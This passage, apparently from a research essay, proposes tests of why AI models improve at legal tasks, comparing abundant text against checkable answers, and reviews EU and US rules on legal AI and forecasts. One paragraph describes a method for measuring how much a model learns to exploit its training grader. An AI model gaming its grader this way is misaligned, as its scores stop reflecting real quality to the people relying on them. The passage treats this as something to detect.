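
The test would use the strongest model from each of three developers at the start of 2027, then their successors at the end of 2028. It would rank each model among the 20 human experts in each subject, to account for differences in difficulty between subjects.

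- If the models rank at least five places higher among the lawyers than among the benefits advisers, the result favors the data-abundance explanation.
- If they rank at least five places higher among the advisers, and the gap has grown by 2028, it favors the verifiability explanation.
- If the lawyers' panel ranks them near the top for setting out the arguments but at least five places lower for choosing between them, it favors the mixed view.

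Smaller differences could easily be noise. The models might also beat the advisers only because computers are better than people at arithmetic. A second step would address this by training copies of one open model whose developer has published its training text, such as Ai2's OLMo. In each subject, one copy would train on more text and another would practice with rewards, using the same amount of computing. If the extra text helped more in both subjects, that would support the data-abundance explanation. If practice helped a lot with benefits but little with constitutional law, and the extra text helped little with either, that would support the verifiability explanation.

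Nine lawyers can't grade many thousands of attempts, so the rewards for constitutional practice would have to come from a model that imitates the panel. If practice failed there, that model's grading could be the cause. This wouldn't be a defense of the data-abundance explanation, because the other explanation is that costly, imperfect checks hold models back.

### Fixing the ratings in advance

If models improve at a task, supporters of the checkable-answers explanation can easily point to a rubric and say the task had become checkable. Supporters of the data-abundance explanation can likewise point to synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Suppose models become good at drafting shareholders' agreements for family companies. A developer may have had a model write 100,000 practice agreements, so supporters can say that text was abundant.

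Synthetic data also makes the explanations hard to separate. Developers can generate many answers, keep those that pass a check, and train the next model to predict their text. The improvement then comes from both the text and the checking.

To prevent this, an independent group could publish ratings for each task before anyone tests the models. The table of seven kinds of legal work is too coarse, since a rating of "medium" fits most results. For text, the group could count relevant documents that people had written and published by the end of 2026. Developers would report synthetic text separately. Synthetic text that a check had selected would count as checking, and the rest would count as text.

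The group should rate a rubric by how well it reproduces expert comparisons, not by how easy it is to apply. When lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues used expert-written rubrics, the document meant to be better came out ahead only 54% of the time, compared with 67% when lawyers compared documents directly. Using the rubrics also took more than twice as long. The rubrics were a poor check on intended quality, although they may have covered different qualities from the ones the researchers varied. It would be reasonable to count a rubric as reliable only if it agrees with a majority of nine lawyers on at least 80% of document pairs.

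During training, developers could use the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), in which a stronger model from another family grades the same answers as the training grader. The share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met shows how much the model has learned to exploit that grader. A growing share might explain why training failed, but it shouldn't change the published rating, because supporters of the checkable-answers explanation could then blame every failure on a bad check.

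### Capability and permission

Adoption is poor evidence for either explanation, because the law may prohibit using a model for work it can do, and people may use a model for work it does badly.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Courts may use them, but the Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this date covers the administration of justice and notes that it is fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

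The change may have little visible effect by the end of 2028. Systems in use before December 2027 come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court could therefore keep using an older system through 2028 without meeting the duties.

European data protection law adds another limit by giving people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. As Nagl explains, the EU's highest court has held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Nagl writes about exams, but a judge who routinely signed a model's drafts would raise a similar question.

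In the United States, limits on legal AI come mostly from court rules and lawyers' professional duties. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. A client can sue a lawyer for negligent work even if a model drafted it. State laws restrict who may practice law, so selling AI legal advice directly to the public is risky. These rules leave much more room for AI in a law firm's internal drafts than in advice that no lawyer has reviewed.

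Rules on use can also affect capability indirectly. If lawyers and arbitrators have to review every AI draft, their corrections give developers checks they wouldn't otherwise have.

### Published forecasts

Forecasts about legal AI tend to be too broad to compare closely with these predictions. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 44% of legal work tasks in the United States. They based this on descriptions of what each occupation does and gave no date. The estimate also doesn't separate easily checked tasks from others, a distinction that matters a great deal for the two explanations. Wei's prediction makes that distinction, but it has no date either.

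Posner expects judges to rely more on AI. That depends mainly on whether they are allowed to, so it could happen even if models made no progress on contested standards.

Chief Justice John Roberts predicted in his 2023 report on the federal courts that human judges would be around for a while but that AI would significantly affect their work, particularly in trial courts. His reasons resemble both explanations. Many appeals, he wrote, depend on whether a lower court abused its discretion, a standard with fact-specific gray areas that make answers hard to check. Others concern how the law should develop in new areas, where AI can draw only on existing information. The second reason implies that models will do worst on new questions, even when judges largely agree on the answers. The first will look stronger if models instead do worst on old questions that still divide judges.
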